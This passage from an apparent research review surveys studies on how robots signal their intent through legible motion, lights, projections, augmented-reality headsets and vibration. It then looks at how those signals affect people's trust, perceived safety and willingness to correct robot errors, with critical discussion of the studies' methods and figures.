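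The researchers also looked at whether the benefit depended on walking speed. Compared with no legibility, Social Momentum reduced distracted people's average acceleration by 0.12 m/s² at a fairly slow walk and by 0.25 m/s² at a fairly fast one. The test of whether speed changed the effect was not significant. A larger benefit for fast walkers seems plausible, since they have less time to adjust and would gain more from an early signal, but it needs a study of its own.

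### More than one pedestrian

In both of these studies, as in the one by Pacchierotti and colleagues, one person met one robot in a straight hallway. When there are more people, a swerve that helps one pedestrian can hinder another. For example, if two people approach side by side, a robot that moves to its right makes room for the person on its left but blocks the other.

The original work on *Social Momentum* was meant for crowded scenes. In simulations, the method produced paths that wound around one another in simpler patterns than those from common collision-avoidance methods. A user study suggested that observers draw inferences more easily from simpler patterns. These results give reason to expect that people could read the robot more easily in a crowd. But the people in the study were observers, so it doesn't show how they would behave while walking among the robots.

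Mavrogiannis, Hutchinson and colleagues (2019), in *Effects of Distinct Robot Navigation Strategies on Human Behavior*, addressed that question more directly by studying people's behavior around a robot in a crowded environment. Like the hallway studies, they measured people's path irregularity and acceleration. These measures are useful in a crowd because researchers don't have to decide which pedestrian the robot was signaling to. But the measures can't show whether someone walked smoothly because they understood the robot or because it kept its distance.

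Where there is little room to swerve, a robot may need another way to show which side it will pass on. Ikeda and colleagues cite a 2020 hallway study by Hart and colleagues in which a robot that used gaze had fewer conflicts with pedestrians than one that used turn-signal lights. They also cite *You Are In My Way* (Angelopoulos, Rossi and colleagues, 2022), in which pointing gestures led to fewer conflicts than gaze. Turning a head or pointing an arm takes much less room than moving the whole robot aside, and the robot can do it before it has to change course.

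## Do lights, projections and augmented reality show intent better than motion?

An intent display is any signal of a robot's next action other than its task motion, such as a light, a projected arrow or an augmented-reality overlay, which draws graphics over a person's view of the room. These displays can show a person more than the robot's path can, and can do so before the robot moves. It is less clear that people understand them better than legible motion, because most researchers have compared their displays with no signal.

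Pascher, Schneegass and colleagues (2023), in *How to Communicate Robot Motion Intent*, counted 172 signals in 77 papers. The robot's body produced 50 of them, for example through its path, its gaze or a nod. Another 64 came from hardware attached to the robot, such as lights and projectors. Devices that the person wore or held produced 50, and the surroundings only 8. Just over half announced a movement. The robot used the others to draw the person's attention, show its state, or ask the person to do something, such as open a door.

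### What each channel can carry

| Channel | What it can show | What it demands |
|---|---|---|
| Legible path | Which of a few goals or passing sides the robot has chosen | A good viewing angle and room for the robot to swerve |
| Lights | A state, a turn to the left or right, or the start of a movement | A view of the robot and knowledge of the code |
| Written or spoken words | The next action | A shared language, and either a readable sign or a quiet enough place |
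| Projection on the floor | The robot's direction or planned path | A clear patch of floor and suitable lighting |
| Screen near the robot | The whole planned path, from any angle | A glance away from the robot |
| Augmented-reality headset | The whole planned path, drawn where it will happen | Wearing the headset and keeping the graphics aligned |
| Vibrating bracelet | One of a few messages, without the person having to look | Wearing the bracelet and knowing the code |

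Pascher and colleagues expect projections to suit groups better than headset overlays, because everyone nearby can see a projection but only the wearer can see an overlay. Signals built into the robot are also simpler to engineer than overlays, according to *From Novice to Skilled* (2023), because an overlay needs complex tracking to keep the graphics lined up with the real scene.

Legible motion needs no extra equipment, and people can understand it without learning a code. Its main drawbacks are that the robot has to take a detour and can convey only limited information. With a display, the robot can take the direct path and still show where it is going.

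The observer model can represent a display as a change in P(G), the probability a person assigns to each goal before the robot moves. Suppose a light points to the right-hand cup, and the person expects such lights to be right four times out of five. The probability for that cup then starts at 80 percent instead of 50. With the same illustrative scale as in the two-cup example, the direct path raises it to 93 percent at a height of 20 cm, about the same as the bent path without a light.

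If the person thinks the light means the other cup, the right-hand cup gets only 47 percent with the direct path, compared with 78 percent without the light. So a misread display can be worse than no display.

### Headsets compared with no overlay

In a 2018 study, Walker and colleagues had people do a task while a flying robot moved nearby. *Communicating Robot Motion Intent with Augmented Reality* describes a between-subjects design with 60 participants, 12 in each of five conditions. All participants wore a headset. Four groups each saw different graphics, and the fifth saw none.

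The graphics included points along the robot's planned route, an arrow, a large floating eye that looked where the robot was heading, and a small radar map. According to IEEE Spectrum's *AR Makes Robots Better Co-Workers*, people performed best with the route points and liked them most. The arrow worked reasonably well but gave little detail. One participant could tell from the eye where the robot would go, but found the eye very unsettling. Pascher and colleagues add that some people hardly used the radar because they were always facing the robot.

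*Visualizing Robot Intent for Object Handovers with Augmented Reality* (2021) reports that Walker and colleagues' graphics improved task efficiency over a baseline in which people could see only which way the robot was physically turned. The robot's flight path wasn't designed to be legible. Everyone wore a headset, which isolates the effect of the graphics but means the study can't show whether they are worth the trouble of wearing one.

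Rosen, Whitney and colleagues (2017), in *Communicating Robot Arm Motion Intent Through Mixed Reality Head-mounted Displays*, studied a robot arm. A Baxter robot planned 14 movements over a table covered with blocks, and 32 people judged whether each movement would hit a block. Every participant used three methods:

- With a headset, they saw a trail of virtual arms along the planned path and could walk around it.
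- With a monitor, they saw the same trail on a screen and changed the viewpoint with a mouse and keyboard.
- With no visualization, they watched the real arm move and pressed a stop button if they expected a collision.

People judged 76 percent of the movements correctly with the headset, 66 percent with the monitor and 60 percent when they watched the arm. The headset was significantly better than both, but the monitor wasn't significantly better than watching the arm (p = .065). The same information was therefore more useful when people saw it where the movement would happen.

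People also needed less time with the headset, averaging 12.0 seconds per movement compared with 19.4 seconds with the monitor. This is a 38 percent decrease, as Rosen, Whitney and colleagues (2019) report in *Communicating and controlling robot arm motion intent through mixed-reality head-mounted displays*. The 2017 paper mistakenly gives the decrease as 62 percent, which is the headset time as a share of the monitor time.

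The comparison with watching the arm is harder to interpret. In that condition, people saw the path only as the arm followed it, and they had to decide before the arm hit something. They also always did this condition first, so they had the least practice. They had to judge whether some part of the arm would hit a block on the way, which legible motion isn't meant to show. They didn't have to infer the goal, because every movement had the same start and end points. The study is good evidence that a headset can convey a complicated path, but it doesn't show that a headset conveys a goal better than legible motion does.

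All 32 participants enjoyed the headset most, and 30 preferred it for the task. They rated the headset about as usable as watching the arm, although some complained that the graphics were misaligned or that setup took a long time. The headset also had a small field of view and didn't hide parts of the virtual arm that should have been behind real objects.

Other headset studies have a similar baseline. Pascher and colleagues describe one by Tsamis and colleagues, who showed people a robot arm's planned path and the space it would move through. The system improved completion times and robot idle times, and reduced interruptions to people's work. *Seeing Thru Walls* (2021) compared a headset without graphics, one that showed a mobile robot, and one that also showed the robot's planned motion. Everyone used them in that order, so practice could explain part of any improvement.

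### Projected paths and flashing lights

A mobile robot can project its plans onto the floor. Pascher and colleagues summarize work by Chadalavada and colleagues in which a robotic forklift projected its direction and the path it would take. People felt safer around it, could choose safer walking paths, and could get closer without triggering a safety shutdown. A projected path has one advantage over a legible swerve because it shows exactly which part of the floor the robot is about to use.

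*Hey Robot, Which Way Are You Going?* (Hetherington, Croft and Van der Loos, 2021) compared projected arrows with flashing lights and with no cue. In an online study, 229 people watched videos of a mobile robot and rated the arrows as more socially acceptable and easier to understand than the lights. This is probably because an arrow on the floor points to where the robot is going, while people have to work out what a flashing light means. The study collected only ratings, so it didn't test whether people predicted the robot's movement correctly. It also had no legible-motion condition.

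A hallway experiment by Fernandez and colleagues (2018) shows that people can misread a robot's lights. The robot used LED turn signals, like those on a car, when it met a person. *Interaction and Autonomy in RoboCup@Home and Building-Wide Intelligence* (2018) reports that the robot and the person came into conflict in 90 percent of encounters. The rate fell to 20 percent when people saw the robot signal and turn at the far end of the hallway before the encounter. The researchers call this a passive demonstration, because nobody has to explain the signal.

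A blinking light on the left could mean that the robot is moving left or that the person should pass on the left, and only one of these readings avoids a conflict. The demonstration probably helped people interpret the light correctly by pairing it with a movement, or it may only have alerted them that this robot changes sides. Either way, people understood the light largely because they had already seen the robot move.

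Unfamiliarity with a signal can affect the results of studies that compare untrained people's responses. In the hallway study by Hart and colleagues, a robot that used gaze had fewer conflicts than one with turn signals, but this may be partly because the lights were unfamiliar. The study doesn't show that lights would still do worse once people knew what they meant.

### Displays compared with body movement

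The widest recent comparison is *Do Robots Need Body Language?* (Cohen, Bharath and colleagues, 2026). In it, 210 people recruited online each watched ten short videos of Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm. The robot was about to turn, pass someone, start moving, or deal with a pedestrian at a crosswalk. In some videos it leaned, crouched or moved its arm to show what it would do. In others it used lights, written words or speech, or gave no signal. After each video, people chose the robot's next action from six options, including "Other".

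| Signal | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| None | 14% |
| Body movement | 44% |
| Lights | 58% |
| Spoken phrase | 82% |
| Written phrase | 88% |

Every signal worked significantly better than none, and words worked far better than body movement. However, the words made the task very easy, because the robot displayed or spoke phrases such as "turning left" and "Turn Left" was one of the possible answers. Cohen and colleagues also mounted the display visibly and enlarged it in every video. A pedestrian on a noisy street who has to notice a small sign would probably do worse, and the researchers say that online videos may overestimate how well explicit signals work.

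With no signal, people predicted the robot correctly 14 percent of the time, about what they would score by picking one of six answers at random. Yet their average confidence was 4.7 out of 7. Body movement raised accuracy to 44 percent but lowered confidence to 4.2, which is a good reason not to rely on ratings of clarity alone.

These body movements were closer to displays than to legible motion in the strict sense. The robot followed the same path in each scenario whatever it signaled, and the researchers didn't optimize its movements for legibility. The result therefore provides little evidence about how words would compare with a path designed to reveal the robot's goal.

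Smaller comparisons don't consistently favor lights or body movement. Pascher and colleagues describe an experiment by Koay and colleagues with a robot that guided people with hearing loss. Head movements were better than a flashing LED strip at getting people to follow the robot, and Koay and colleagues thought this was because the movements were easier to interpret. But *Seeing Thru Walls* cites a study by May and colleagues in which people felt more comfortable when a mobile robot used lights than when it used gaze.

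LeMasurier and colleagues (2021) tested six ways for a Baxter robot to show which arm it was about to move in a shared workspace. Three used lights and three used motion, and the signals in each group varied in distance from the workspace. Pascher and colleagues report that an LED bracelet, the light closest to the workspace, was the most noticeable and least confusing signal. A small side-to-side movement of the robot's hand also received fairly high ratings.

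The bracelet's success suggests that where a signal appears can matter as much as whether it is a light or a movement. Someone watching their own hands is more likely to notice a light near the robot's hand than one on its head. But the signals only had to show that an arm was about to move. A light that does this well may not help show which object the arm will reach for.

### Adding a signal to communicative motion

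In *Efficient and Trustworthy Social Navigation Via Explicit and Implicit Robot-Human Communication*, Che, Okamura and Sadigh (2018) test more directly what a display adds to motion that already conveys intent. Twelve people crossed a room while a small wheeled robot drove across their path. In half of the trials, the robot planned mainly to let the person go first, and in the other half it planned to go first. People remembered arithmetic questions as they walked between two tables so that they wouldn't concentrate only on the robot.

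Each person did 20 trials with each of three versions of the robot. The baseline version only avoided collisions. The second predicted how the person would respond to its movements, so it slowed down early when it was going to yield. The third moved the same way but could also signal through a vibrating device that the person wore. Three short pulses meant that the person should go first, and one long vibration meant that the robot would. Everyone learned this code before the experiment and passed a test on it.

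The researchers recorded how often people walked in front of the robot. They should have done so when the robot meant to yield, and passed behind it when it didn't:

| Robot's intent | Baseline | Communicative motion | Motion and vibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let the person go first | 33% in front | 72% in front | 94% in front |
| Go first itself | 55% in front | 50% in front | 11% in front |

Averaged over both kinds of trial, people made the appropriate choice 39 percent of the time with the baseline, 61 percent with communicative motion, and 92 percent with communicative motion and vibration together.

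Communicative motion helped only when the robot yielded (p = .005 compared with the baseline). When the robot intended to go first, people chose about as often to walk in front of it as behind it. Understandably, a robot that slows down early is clearly yielding, while one that keeps going may still slow down later. The vibration resolved that doubt and significantly improved on motion alone when the robot intended to go first (p = .027).

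The benefit for walking distance was smaller. When the robot yielded, people walked an average of 6.62 m with motion alone and 6.42 m with vibration added; when the robot went first, they walked 6.68 m and 6.64 m. Neither difference was significant, although in most comparisons people took significantly shorter paths than with the baseline. People may choose the correct order of crossing without saving much distance. Their trust ratings rose much more clearly, from 3.3 out of 7 with the baseline to 4.6 with communicative motion and 6.6 with vibration added.

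This result strongly supports adding a signal to motion, at least when everyone knows what the signal means. People also had a chance to learn what the robot's movements meant, because the first ten trials in each session were practice and the researchers told them the robot's true intent after each one. The statistical analysis seems to have treated the three sets of results as coming from 36 different people instead of 12. In a within-subjects design, that usually makes a real difference harder to detect, so it isn't a strong reason to doubt the result.

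The experiment can't show whether the motion was still necessary once the vibration was added, because no version combined the vibration with ordinary driving. Pascher and colleagues cite the study as evidence that people may prioritize signals on their own body over signals on the robot, but it doesn't establish this, since people could have been relying on both.

### When do two signals help more than one?

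Aubert and colleagues had a robot and a person take items from the same bins. The robot signaled its next bin through its motion, a display showing the bin's number, or both. Pascher and colleagues report that the combination conveyed where the robot would go better than either signal alone. However, the display didn't significantly reduce how often the two got in each other's way, so, as with the tea orders, understanding the robot sooner didn't necessarily make the shared work go better.

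*It's your turn!* (2021) also favors combining signals. In its virtual pick-and-place task, people had to work out what to do when a robot arm stopped working. A gesture by the arm or a light on its gripper alone worked about as well as no signal, and only the two together did noticeably better. Between 20 and 40 percent of people understood immediately in the first round, compared with 70 to 85 percent in the second, so having seen the situation once seems to have mattered more than the choice of signal.

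Cohen and colleagues found that adding a second signal with the same meaning didn't make people more accurate than an explicit signal alone, though pairs of explicit signals produced the highest confidence, about 6.1 out of 7. People were already right 88 percent of the time with a written phrase, so they had little room to improve.

The observer model predicts this pattern. In the two-cup example, the light raises the probability of the right-hand cup from 78 to 93 percent on the direct path, but only from 92 to 98 percent on the bent path. A second signal therefore helps most when the first leaves doubt, as the robot's motion did when the robot planned to cross first. A second signal can also reach someone who missed the first. The model leaves out this benefit, and an online video of a robot is unlikely to reveal it.

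Cohen and colleagues also tested conflicting signals. People's confidence fell more when the robot's body suggested one action and its words or lights another than when two explicit signals conflicted. Still, it didn't fall below the level for no signal, and differences in trust weren't significant. Participants watched the robot on a screen, where the contradictions had no consequences for them, so people standing in its way might react more strongly.

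Che and colleagues used their pedestrian model to simulate a robot that signals that it will go first but then slows down to yield. The simulated person believes the signal initially but starts to doubt it as the robot slows. This is only a prediction, but it suggests that a display can't entirely replace readable motion, because people will keep checking the signal against what the robot does.

In simulated crossings, their planner also used the vibration only when it was unclear who would go first. It left the vibration off when the robot started so close to the crossing point that the person would obviously let it pass, or so far away that the person would obviously go first. This would spare people many unnecessary messages, but they would have to understand that no signal doesn't mean the robot is about to yield.

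## Do people trust a legible robot more, or feel safer near it?

There is little evidence that legible motion by itself makes people trust a robot more or feel safer near it. Ratings of trust and safety depend more clearly on how fast the robot moves, how close it comes and whether it gives way. These behaviors can vary independently of legibility, so a robot can make its goal obvious while still passing quickly and close to someone's face.

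### Trust, perceived safety and comfort

Trust is a willingness to rely on the robot. *Dominance and Movement Cues of Robot Motion* (Reinhardt, Pereira and colleagues, 2017) defines it as a person's willingness to be vulnerable to the robot's actions because they expect it to do something important, whether or not they can monitor it or step in. Perceived safety is the expectation that the robot will do no harm, which may differ from how safe it actually is. Comfort is freedom from unease or annoyance.

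Trusting a robot and feeling safe near it don't always go together. Someone may be sure that an arm won't hit them and still dislike how near it comes, or may feel safe beside a small robot that they wouldn't trust to carry a glass.

Reinhardt and colleagues measured trust by asking people to rate their agreement with "I trust the system" and "I can rely on the system" on a five-point scale. A separate predictability scale included "The system state was always clear to me" and the reverse-scored "The system reacts unpredictably".

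Measures of perceived safety are less direct. On the safety scale of the Godspeed questionnaire, which is common in human-robot interaction, people rate their feelings between pairs of words such as anxious and relaxed, or agitated and calm, so the scale also measures comfort. To use two invented examples, "I thought the robot might hit me" would be closer to perceived safety, and "I disliked how close the robot came" would be closer to comfort. The two are partly related, since people who expect harm are rarely comfortable. *Bridging Requirements, Planning, and Evaluation*, a review of robots that move among people, links discomfort to reduced perceived safety. But on the Godspeed scale, an annoyed participant and a frightened one may get similar scores.

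### Knowing the goal and knowing the path

Lichtenthäler, Lorenz and Kirsch studied legibility and perceived safety in 2012, using a virtual task in which a person's path crossed a robot's. In a related path-crossing study, *Goal-Predictability vs. Trajectory-Predictability*, Lichtenthäler and Kirsch asked whether safety, comfort and reliability are more closely related to knowing where the robot is heading or to knowing how it will get there.

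The distinction matters because legible motion is designed to reveal the robot's goal. Someone who knows that an arm is reaching for the right-hand cup can start on the correct order, but to feel safe they also need to know whether its elbow will hit their hand.

Correlations between ratings don't show which kind of knowledge makes people feel safe. A participant who likes a robot may give it high ratings for everything, and one who feels safe may decide afterwards that its movements were easy to read. Experiments that vary the robot's movement are more informative.

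In *Auswirkung von Autonomie und Geschwindigkeit in der virtuellen Mensch-Roboter-Kollaboration* (2013), a German conference paper on robot autonomy and speed, Koppenborg, Lungfiel and colleagues had 28 people work with an industrial arm in virtual reality. The arm held up workpieces for inspection and sorted them as the person instructed, while the person also did a production task alone. For one group, the arm repeated a pattern of movements that people could learn, while for the other it often changed direction and strayed from its path. Everyone worked with the arm at 75 cm/s and at 140 cm/s.

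People took an average of 4.3 seconds to answer an inspection task correctly when the arm repeated its movement pattern and 4.9 seconds when it didn't, a difference that just missed significance (p = .055). They rated the work as more of an effort with the fast arm (44.7 points) than with the slower one (40.7 points, p < .05). Measures of anxiety and perceived danger were also higher with the fast arm, but these effects were small.

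*Effects of movement speed and predictability in human–robot collaboration*, a 2017 article by Koppenborg and colleagues, reports the same division. Performance was worse when the robot's paths were less predictable, and ratings of task load and anxiety were higher when it moved faster. The two publications describe such similar experiments that the second adds little independent support.

Neither path was legible in the strict sense. The predictable arm was easy to anticipate because it repeated its movements, and the unpredictable one was erratic as well as unfamiliar. The comparison is therefore closer to one between functional and predictable motion than to one between predictable and legible motion. It supports avoiding erratic movement, but it doesn't show that legible motion, such as a sideways swing towards a cup, would make people calmer.

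A virtual arm can't hurt people, so they may react less strongly to it. *A Comparison of the Psychological Effects of Robot Motion* describes a direct test of this, in which people did a visual search task while a robot repeatedly extended its arm towards them. The robot's motion made them perform worse and feel more anxious, both in a real room and in virtual copies of it. But it increased their workload much less in virtual reality, so the effort ratings from the virtual factory may be too low. Rocking Robots' *unpredictable robot movements lead to human discomfort* describes another virtual experiment, led by Yuta Matsubara at Toyohashi University of Technology in Japan. The researchers concluded that uncertainty about a robot's motion keeps people more alert.

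How a robot slows down may matter as well as its top speed. In *Collaborative Meat Processing in Virtual Reality* (2018), participants preferred that a large industrial robot slow down gradually as it approached them rather than approach faster and brake abruptly. They may have preferred this because the gradual slowdown showed early that the robot was going to stop, or because the robot approached more slowly.

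### Does it help more to signal or to give way?

In a study by Reinhardt and colleagues, 25 people assembled sandwiches from card ingredients while a robot arm moved over the same table and mimed pouring seasoning on the sandwiches. A sensor tracked the person, and the robot continually checked whether they could collide before it had time to stop. If they could, the robot either carried on or stopped until the way was clear, depending on the version. In half of the versions it also backed off for one second, as a person might when two people reach for the same object. This cue showed that the robot had detected the person, but it didn't reveal its goal.

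Each participant experienced all four versions once:

| What the robot did when a collision was possible | Trust (1–5) | Predictability (1–5) | Person's task time | Robot's task time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carried on | 2.63 | 3.21 | 60.2 s | 80.2 s |
| Backed off, then carried on | 3.01 | 3.23 | 60.8 s | 85.1 s |
| Stopped | 3.31 | 3.25 | 57.6 s | 119.6 s |
| Backed off and stopped | 3.31 | 3.17 | 59.5 s | 124.9 s |

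The only significant difference between any two versions was in trust. The robot that backed off and stopped scored 0.68 points higher than the one that carried on (p = .025), a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations. Predictability ratings hardly differed between versions.

Those two versions differ in both respects, so the significant result can't show which change mattered, but the other averages give some indication. Stopping raised trust by 0.49 points on average, and backing off by 0.19. Once the robot stopped for people, backing off added nothing. Reinhardt and colleagues compared the four versions as a single set; a statistical analysis with stopping and backing off as separate factors would have tested this properly.

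The robot that gave way by backing off and stopping took 56 percent longer to do its job than the one that carried on, and people finished their own part no sooner. Participants disagreed about whether they liked the robot giving way. One said that it felt like a coworker when it stopped, while another complained that it was "obstructing me". A third preferred the robot that ignored them, because its next move was easier to estimate.

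A robot can also give way by planning a different route. Lasota and Shah (2015), in *Analyzing the Effects of Human-Aware Motion Planning on Close-Proximity Human–Robot Collaboration*, compared a robot that planned around the person's expected movement with one that took the shortest path. The robot's motion adapted to the person's intent without being designed to show its own. With the adaptive robot:

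- People completed the task 5.57 percent faster.
- Person and robot moved at the same time 19.9 percent more.
- The person was idle 2.96 percent less and the robot 17.3 percent less.
- The distance between them was 15.1 percent greater.

Participants also felt safer and more comfortable with the adaptive robot and were more satisfied with it as a teammate. People in the tea-order experiment felt no safer with legible motion than with direct motion. The evidence on felt safety favors adapting to the person, although the two experiments used different tasks, so their results can't be compared directly.

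The difference from the sandwich task may lie in how the robot gives way. A robot that stops in front of someone waits until they move, while one that goes around them can keep working. This would explain why giving way added so much time in one experiment and saved some in the other. The extra distance may also account for much of the feeling of safety, since people can notice that a robot is farther away without understanding its intentions.

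But adapting can make a robot harder to anticipate. *Perceived safety in human–cobot interaction for fixed-path and real-time motion planning algorithms* (Tusseyeva, Oleinikov and colleagues, 2022) tested 48 people's responses to four ways of controlling a collaborative arm. In all four, the robot protected people by monitoring its speed and their distance. People felt safer when it followed a fixed path than when it continually replanned its route, at least when it didn't also adjust its speed to their heart rate. Slowing the robot according to heart rate reduced productivity without making people feel safer.

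This seems to contradict Lasota and Shah's findings, but the robots replanned for different reasons. Tusseyeva and colleagues' robot replanned to stay productive, whereas Lasota and Shah's planned around the person and ended up farther away. People may welcome a change of path that gives them room and dislike one that only gets the robot to its goal sooner.

*Improved Mutual Understanding for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Grushko, Vysocký and colleagues, 2021) likewise argues that workers can become anxious when a robot changes its path and approaches them without indicating its plan. The paper therefore combines a planner that takes the person into account with devices that communicate the planned path by touch. In the room-crossing experiment by Che and colleagues, vibrations raised trust well above the level achieved by motion alone, but people there had to decide who would go first. The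 sandwich makers had no such decision to make. When the robot stopped for them, most (22) kept working and only three drew back to let it pass.

### Inferring trust from behavior

Questionnaires usually come at the end of a trial, so they miss changes during it. In *Estimating Trust in Human-Robot Collaboration through Behavioral Indicators and Explainability*, Campagna, Lagomarsino and colleagues (2025) tried to infer people's trust from how they moved.

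A robot arm carried a beaker to 14 students and research staff and poured its contents into a beaker they held. The researchers told them the chemicals were hazardous, although the beakers contained coarse salt. Each person completed 16 cycles. The robot varied how long it took to bring the beaker, how much distance it kept and how high it raised its hand. From the second cycle on, the person chose whether the latest movement or their favorite so far better promoted trust.

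The researchers then trained a model to predict these choices from motion data. Its accuracy was 84 percent, and its most influential inputs were the person's reaction time and their attention to the task. There are several reasons to doubt that a robot could read trust this well:

- The 14 people made only 210 choices. The researchers added 630 artificial data points and gave each the majority label of its five nearest real ones. They appear to have done this before setting aside data for testing, in which case much of the test measured how well the model could recover labels copied from neighboring points.
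- The model may have seen other choices by the same people during training, so its accuracy with a new person could be lower.
- A choice between two movements shows a preference, as the researchers acknowledge, and not an absolute level of trust. Someone might prefer a movement because it is quicker.

The reaction-time measure has a further problem. It is the gap between the start of the robot's movement and the start of the person's, divided by how long the robot's movement takes:

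```
reaction-time score = |person's start − robot's start| / duration of robot's movement
```

If a person always starts two seconds after the robot, the score is 0.2 when the robot takes 10 seconds and 0.4 when it takes five. The robot's duration was among the things that varied, so the model could partly have been detecting how fast the robot moved.

Campagna and colleagues also included a score for legibility, and found that higher scores did not consistently go with more trust. This is little evidence about legible motion, because the score rises as the path gets straighter. In the two-cup example, the direct path would score higher than the bent one that makes the goal clear. The person also knew where the beaker was going, so they had no goal to infer.

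Individual behavior was hard to interpret as well. Participants tended to prefer the new movement when they paid much less attention to the task, perhaps because they felt confident, but one participant showed the opposite pattern. Earlier researchers had similarly disagreed about body movement, with some treating a lot of it as a sign of discomfort and others treating freezing as a sign of mistrust. A robot that learned one rule for everybody would misjudge some people.

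### Why ratings and behavior can differ

In the tea-order experiment, people recognized the robot's goal sooner with legible motion but didn't rate the robot significantly higher on trust or safety. In the sandwich task, trust ratings differed but people's working times did not.

The tea-order ratings were probably already too high to rise much further. That can't explain the flat predictability scores in the sandwich task, which were close to the middle of the scale.

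Participants may also trust the experimenter more than the robot. Most people assume that a university won't let a machine injure them, and they can see a researcher nearby. They may therefore feel safe whatever path the arm takes, or agree that they can rely on the robot when they are relying on the researcher with the stop button. Telling participants that salt is a dangerous chemical raises the apparent stakes, but those who are research staff may well guess that it is harmless.

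Some questions are too general to distinguish between two competent robots. "I trust the system" doesn't specify what the person trusts it to do, and both robots may deserve the same answer. A forced choice, as in the tea-order experiment, can reveal a preference that such questions miss, but preferring a robot is not the same as trusting it. More specific questions would help, such as whether the person would turn their back on the robot while it works, and an experiment could then check whether they do.

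Attention may matter too. In the hallway study, people who were listening to a spoken passage moved more smoothly around legible robots but did not rate them significantly higher.

### Should a legible robot be trusted more?

Higher trust is an improvement only up to the point that the robot's reliability justifies. Campagna and colleagues point out that operators who trust a robot too little can underuse it and become overloaded, while too much trust can lead to damaged equipment or collisions.

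Suppose a robot brings the right part 95 times out of 100. Someone who checks every part catches all five mistakes. If clearer motion reassures them so that they check only 40 parts at random, they catch two mistakes on average and miss three. Their trust has gone up, and the work has got worse. (The numbers are invented.)

If a robot's early movement reliably shows where it is going, people can reasonably trust that movement when they plan their own. But an arm can move just as clearly towards the wrong part, so legible motion is not evidence that the robot has chosen well. People may not distinguish between trusting a robot's motion and trusting its choices. In the block-sorting experiment, HERB's delayed release made more people follow a suggestion that did nothing to improve the sorting.

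The extra trust in the sandwich task was easier to justify, because a robot that stops when a collision is possible is less likely to hit someone. To test whether legibility leads to well-placed trust, researchers would have to vary how often the robot makes mistakes as well as how clearly it moves. If legible motion helps, people's trust should differ more between reliable and unreliable robots when both are easy to read than when neither is. If legibility raised trust in both equally, that would mean people trusted the unreliable robot more because it moved clearly.

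## Do people step in sooner when a legible robot is about to err?

Researchers have not yet shown that people correct a robot's mistakes sooner when it moves legibly. In the most direct test, legible motion made no significant difference to when people stepped in or how well they told failures from successes. The evidence is better for a related benefit in shared autonomy, where people steer less when the robot's motion shows that it has correctly inferred what they want.

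### The case for earlier correction

A supervisor who knows which of two cups a robot should fetch has to notice when it reaches for the other one, decide that this is a mistake, and act in time to correct it. Legible motion reveals the robot's goal early, so it should let the supervisor notice sooner.

The observer model gives a rough estimate of how much sooner a supervisor could step in. Suppose the robot should fetch the left-hand cup but reaches for the right-hand one, and the supervisor steps in once the probability that the robot is going for the wrong cup is 90 percent. On the same illustrative scale as before, that happens after the hand has traveled 28 cm on the direct path but only 20 cm on the bent one. At 20 cm per second, the supervisor steps in 0.4 seconds sooner on the bent path.

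The gain is smaller if the supervisor expects the robot to be right. A supervisor who thinks it picks the wrong cup only one time in ten needs more evidence to be 90 percent confident that it is making a mistake. The hand travels 38 cm on the direct path and 36 cm on the bent one before the supervisor is that confident. The difference is small because by then the target is fairly clear on both paths. So legible motion may help least with the rare mistakes of a reliable robot, which are the ones a supervisor is most likely to overlook.

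The argument also applies only to mistakes about the goal. A legible path shows which cup the robot is reaching for, but it doesn't show that the gripper will close 2 cm too far to the left.

### Sixty people supervising a robot

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, tested the argument with 60 people from a university community. A robot arm had to place colored shapes into holes of the same color. The participant stood beside the arm and could grab it at any time to guide it to the right hole. Each person supervised 64 placements, and the researchers analyzed only the first correction in each.

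The study had a between-subjects design with six groups of 10. The researchers programmed a weak robot to succeed in 25 percent of its placements and a strong one to succeed in 75 percent. In half of the planned failures, the robot went to a hole of the wrong color, and in the other half it just missed the right hole. Each robot moved predictably, legibly, or illegibly, with illegible movements starting out towards holes the robot wasn't going to use.

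Participants believed that the robot was learning from their corrections and that they would earn a bonus for each successful placement. In fact the robot followed a fixed script, and everyone received the full bonus.

Wang and colleagues expected people to correct a legible robot earlier and to predict its failures more accurately. They found no evidence for or against the first hypothesis, and legibility had no significant effect on accuracy. The averages for legible and predictable motion were close:

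| Robot | Motion | Time until correction | Share of the path left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Predictable | 13.48 s | 14.2% |
| Strong | Legible | 13.60 s | 16.1% |
| Weak | Predictable | 14.30 s | 4.6% |
| Weak | Legible | 14.79 s | 4.4% |

The robot's competence mattered more than its kind of motion. With both kinds of motion, people corrected the strong robot significantly earlier than the weak one. According to the paper, they failed to correct 11.3 percent of the weak robot's failures, compared with 2.8 percent of the strong robot's. They made unneeded corrections in 2.0 percent of the weak robot's successful placements and 9.8 percent of the strong robot's.

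The researchers had predicted the opposite, that people would trust the strong robot and so give it more leeway. They now suggest that people expect a lot of a capable robot and step in at the first hint that it might fall short. People may give a weak robot the benefit of the doubt and wait until it is clearly about to fail.

### A problem with the error rates

The timing results fit this explanation, but the missed and unneeded corrections support it less strongly because the published numbers are inconsistent. Thirty people each supervised the weak robot through 48 planned failures, or 1,440 in all. If they had missed 11.3 percent of these and made unneeded corrections in 2.0 percent of the other 480 placements, they would have made about 1,290 corrections, but the paper's appendix lists 1,411.

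The paper may have switched the labels on two of its measures. It reports that 4.1 percent of the weak robot's uncorrected placements were failures, compared with 7.1 percent of the strong robot's. If these figures are actually the shares of failures that people missed, then people missed about 59 of the weak robot's failures, which is 11.6 percent of the 509 placements they left alone. That is close to the 11.3 percent that the paper reports as missed corrections, and the same switch roughly fits the strong robot's figures.

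If so, people missed more of the strong robot's failures, as the researchers had predicted, and made unneeded corrections in about 6 percent of successful placements with either robot. The published difference would then mostly reflect the weak robot's higher failure rate. This is an inference from the counts and would need checking against the data. Either way, legible motion made no significant difference to any of these rates.

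### Why might legible motion have made no difference?

People had little reason to act early. The supposed bonus depended on whether the shape ended up in the right hole, so waiting didn't reduce it as long as they caught the arm in time. Waiting also meant less work, because they only had to guide the arm over the last few centimeters. On average, people let the weak robot complete about 95 percent of its path before correcting it. By then, a direct path shows the goal as clearly as a legible one.

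The near misses also made an effect harder to detect. In those trials the robot headed for roughly the right place, so people could see the mistake only at the end, however the robot moved. The paper's averages combine these trials with the wrong-color failures, where legible motion could help.

The study had only 10 people in each group, so it could have missed a moderate benefit, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. They also analyzed the timing as if every correction were independent, which tends to make differences look more certain than they are. This is a reason for caution about the effect of competence, but it can't explain why the study found no effect of legibility.

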